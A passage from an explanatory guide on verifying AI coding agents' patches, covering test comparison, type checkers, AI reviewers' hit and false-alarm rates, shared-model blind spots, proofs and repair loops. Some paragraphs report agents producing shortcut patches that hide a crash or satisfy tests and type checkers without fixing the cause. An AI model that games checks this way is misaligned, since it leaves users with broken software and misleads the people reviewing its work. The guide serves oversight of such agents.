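Random inputs can miss rare cases, though. Suppose an agent cleans up the code that applies the shop's discount and changes "over $100" to "$100 or more". The two versions differ only for an order of exactly $100. A program that tries 1,000 random totals between $0.01 and $1,000 has about a 1% chance of finding the difference, so testers also add values at and around each limit in the code.

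Some newer tools have a language model write the inputs. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) shows the model which public functions lead to the changed code, and then which changed lines its tests have not yet reached. It looks for different outputs or errors and discards tests that give inconsistent results. It found differences in 78.2% of 463 pull requests, but this isn't a bug detection rate, because many pull requests are supposed to change what the program does.

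*DeepDiff* (2026) found that running a patched program alone on harmless inputs identified 6% of incorrect security patches, while comparing it with the unpatched program identified 64%. Comparison can also flag changes the developers intended, so somebody still has to judge each difference.

Comparison would not find the cancellation bug. The nightly program is identical in both versions and ships a cancelled order in either one.

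### Type checkers and static analysis

Static analysis looks for faults without running the code. A type checker, for example, confirms that a function expecting a number never receives text. These tools are fast and good at finding mistakes like the undefined `cache` variable that stayed in firecrawl for 42 days.

In compiled languages, the compiler catches many of the errors. *LLVM-Bench* (2026) tested models on bugs in LLVM, a large compiler project. Of the incorrect patches that could be applied to the code, only 17.9% compiled, so the build stopped the rest before any test ran. An agent that can compile its own work will often fix such errors before anyone sees them. The errors that remain are more like those of Claude Opus 4.6 on RoadmapBench, where most failures came from code that compiled but behaved incorrectly.

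The way developers write their code affects how much a type checker can find. If the shop stores an order's status as ordinary text, the checker has no objection to "cancelled". The developers could instead define a fixed list of statuses and handle each one explicitly:

```python
match order.status:
    case Status.WAITING:
        ship(order)
    case Status.SHIPPED:
        pass
    case _:
        assert_never(order.status)
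```

The last line declares that no other status is possible. When the agent adds `Status.CANCELLED`, the type checker reports an error here, even if the agent never opened this file. But the agent could silence the error by adding a case that ships cancelled orders, which would be wrong but still pass the type checker.

### What do AI reviewers find?

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a patch and comments on it or gives a verdict. It can look for problems that are hard to test for, such as design flaws and misunderstood requirements. But its comments are predictions, and it often misses errors and raises false alarms.

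Pereira and colleagues traced 174 real bugs to the pull requests that introduced them, then had AI reviewers examine those pull requests to measure how many bugs they missed. GPT-5-mini found 33.7% of the bugs and GPT-5.2 found 33.0%. For high-severity bugs, the rates were 49% and 46%. The study excluded bugs that a model judged impossible to spot from the code change, so the rates for all bugs may be lower.

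Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team could easily trust such a tool for its sensible advice and not notice how many bugs it misses.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that AI reviewers identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. In *OpenCodeReview* (2026), Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 found 13% of the known issues, and 16% of its comments matched a known issue, compared with 25–38% for the paper's own tool. Some unmatched comments may have been correct, because the list of known issues was probably incomplete.

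Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, asked three models to accept or reject patches by 35 agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-6 Sol, which caught the most failures, typically rejected 60% of the patches that failed the tests and 22% of those that passed. Gemini 3.5 Flash rejected 34% and 10%. The models saw only the bug report and the patch, so a reviewer that could explore the repository might do better.

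The reviewers accepted more of the failed patches when a stronger agent had written them, even on the same tasks. A team that upgrades its coding agent but keeps its old reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

### Why most alarms can be false

The share of a reviewer's flags that are correct depends on how many of the patches are bad. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of bad patches and 20% of good ones. If 50 of 100 patches are bad, it flags 40 bad patches and 10 good ones, so 80% of its flags are correct. If only 10 of the 100 are bad, it flags 8 bad patches and 18 good ones, so 31% of its flags are correct.

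The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of patches that are bad, d is the share of bad patches that the reviewer flags, and f is the share of good patches that it flags. Applying it to the median rates in Li's study gives these approximate results:

| Reviewer | Bad patches flagged | Good patches flagged | Alarms right if half are bad | Alarms right if a tenth are bad |
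|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 80% | 20% | 80% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 60% | 22% | 73% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 10% | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 13% | 72% | 22% |

As coding agents improve, a larger share of a reviewer's flags will be false alarms, even if the reviewer stays just as accurate. The review can still be useful, because when a tenth of the patches are bad, only about 3% of those the example reviewer doesn't flag are bad. A flag is then a reason to look more closely at a patch, but a poor reason to reject it automatically.

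### Over-correction and repeated review

Asking a model to explain and fix faults can make it reject more correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python functions met their written requirements. On the HumanEval benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly rejected 26% of correct functions when it could answer only yes or no, and 36% when it also had to explain and fix any fault. GPT-4o's rate rose from 26% to 73%. The longer prompt did help Claude catch slightly more bugs, reducing the share of faulty functions it accepted from 2.4% to 0.6%.

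Nearly half of the mistaken explanations cited a logic error, often without an input that would show it. Another 14% relied on an invented requirement. Jin and Chen propose running the original code and the reviewer's suggested fix on the same tests. A developer can similarly ask the reviewer for an input that makes the code fail, then run the code on it.

These reviewers rejected too much, while those in Li's study accepted 40% to 66% of failed patches. The difference may come partly from the tasks, since a short function contains nearly everything a reviewer needs, but a fault in a repository may depend on code outside the patch.

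Asking for another review can also produce more false alarms. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, planted five errors in each of 30 documents and programs and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. A single review found an average of 2.64 errors per item and raised 5.23 false alarms. A second round, after a question-and-answer exchange about the item, brought these averages to 3.03 errors and 8.47 false alarms, increases of 15% and 62%. Only ten of the 30 items were code, and some of the false alarms may have been real errors that nobody had planted.

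Pereira and colleagues got better results when models criticised and revised their own reviews. This raised the detection rate by 3 to 13 percentage points for all four models tested and made the comments more useful. The instructions may explain the difference, because a model revising its list can delete weak comments, while an instruction to find new errors pushes a model to report something.

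### Reviewers that share the author's mistakes

A reviewer based on the same model as the author was trained on the same data and may misread a request in the same way. If a model calculates an insurance premium by wrongly assuming that every year has 365 days, a fresh copy of it will probably accept the result. *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites a study of chip-design code in which agents accepted one another's errors for a similar reason. Models also favour work identified as their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own patches as more correct than identical patches credited to another model.

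A different model can find different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 30 items with their 150 planted errors, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer, since the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the code items alone, a fresh session of Opus 4.6 had the best balance of errors found and false alarms.

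Different models still tend to miss some of the same errors. In the mixed pair, one review found 56 of the 150 errors and the other found 64. Together they found 56.7% of the errors, compared with the roughly 64% expected if their misses were independent.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every possible input. The developer writes a precise statement of what the program must do, a person or a model writes the proof, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step. For the shop, the statement might be that no order is ever both refunded and shipped. The proof would fail while the nightly program shipped cancelled orders, so attempting it would expose the bug.

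There is good evidence that machine-checked proof works when the statement being proved covers the right behaviour. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah used about six years of processor time to look for errors in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. They found hundreds of bugs in other compilers but none in the proved parts of CompCert.

The weak point of a proof is the statement being proved, which may omit a requirement. For example, a sorting function that always returns an empty list satisfies the statement that its output is in ascending order. The statement must also say that the output contains the same items as the input. Similarly, if nobody states that refunded orders must not ship, a proof that `cancel` meets its stated requirements will leave the cancellation bug in place.

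### Returning a fault to the agent

A failing test is usually a good starting point for a repair, because it shows the agent an input, the expected result and the actual result. Research that Song cites suggests that models can't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, but do better when they can run code or use other tools.

The agent may fix only the case it was shown. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested agents on fixing crashes in an operating system's kernel. Some patches skipped the code that crashed, and others replaced a bad value with a valid one without fixing the cause. Similarly, if a program crashes when saving to a full disk, an agent could stop the crash by making the program skip the save, but the user would lose the file. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), an expert found similar shortcuts in compiler patches that had passed every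 test. Developers can make this less likely by hiding a related test from the agent until it finishes.

A written description is better when the test shows a symptom far from its cause. For example, "Cancelled orders still ship because the nightly program treats every unshipped order as waiting" directs the agent to the faulty program. But a wrong description can make working code worse. Suppose a team automatically returns every patch that GPT-6 Sol flags to the agent. If ten of 100 patches are bad, the agent will receive about six bad patches and 20 good ones. If it repairs three of the bad patches but breaks more than three of the good ones, the team will have more bad patches than it started with.

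Some patches need to be redesigned. In the matplotlib example, the agent was changing the wrong part of the program, and another failing test might have led it to make more edits there. A developer who understands the cause should say where the fix belongs and ask the agent to discard its patch.

### When is it better to start again?

Long repair loops are often a bad sign. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents ran their own tests an average of 6.5 times on tasks they failed and 4.8 times on tasks they solved, although harder tasks also need more attempts. Saving each version of a patch makes sense because agents occasionally discard a correct one.

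A restart should normally discard the faulty code as well as the conversation, since clearing the conversation alone made almost no difference in ChainSWE.

Whether to restart with the same model depends on why it failed. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 nine times each on tasks from the Python package manager pdm. GPT-5.5 solved one task in six of nine runs. At that rate, two fresh attempts would have about an 89% chance of at least one success. On another task, GPT-5.5 failed all nine times, while Claude succeeded in four. For that task, switching models would make more sense than trying GPT-5.5 again.

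Fixing the code by hand is best when the edit is quicker to make than to explain. A reviewer could correct the LOG_WARNING() patch in about a minute, which is probably faster than writing instructions and checking another patch.

### Do instruction files prevent mistakes?

Many projects now include a file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with instructions for agents working in the repository. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects with such files. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, and model-written files lowered it by 2 points, but either change could be due to chance. Model-written files raised costs by over 20%, and developer-written files by up to 19%.

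The agents did follow the instructions. They used the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But the codebase overviews in many of the files didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

Khatri's test on 17 tasks had a similar result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of its runs without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5 went from 58.8% to 56.9%. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Khatri also examined attempts that nearly passed and found mostly poor engineering choices. In one, the agent waited for a request to fail and then tried again, when it should have renewed the login token before it expired. A file describing the project would not have prevented this mistake.

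Instruction files seem most useful for facts an agent can't easily discover. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude ran the full suite less often and finished in about a quarter less time, although the comparison covered only five tasks. Both studies measured success with tests, so they could have missed improvements in style or in how well a patch fits the project.

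### Plans and smaller tasks

Plans help most when they supply missing information, as they did for the large models that worked in parallel on two halves of a change. A general instruction to plan first helps less. In SlopCodeBench, it produced cleaner code but no clear gain in correct solutions.

Experienced developers often give an agent only a step or two at a time. Small steps probably help mainly because someone can check each result before the agent builds on it. Suppose a task has five parts and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time. Without checks, it completes the task 33% of the time. If tests catch every error and the agent gets one more attempt at each failed part, with the same chance of success, the completion rate rises to 82%. If a reviewer catches only a third of the errors instead, the rate rises to just 45%, even with no false alarms.

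The real gain would be smaller, because failures cluster. Splitting the work also doesn't help with faults that appear only when the parts run together. The cancellation function and the nightly shipping program would each pass their own tests, so the team needs another test that cancels an order and then runs the shipping program.
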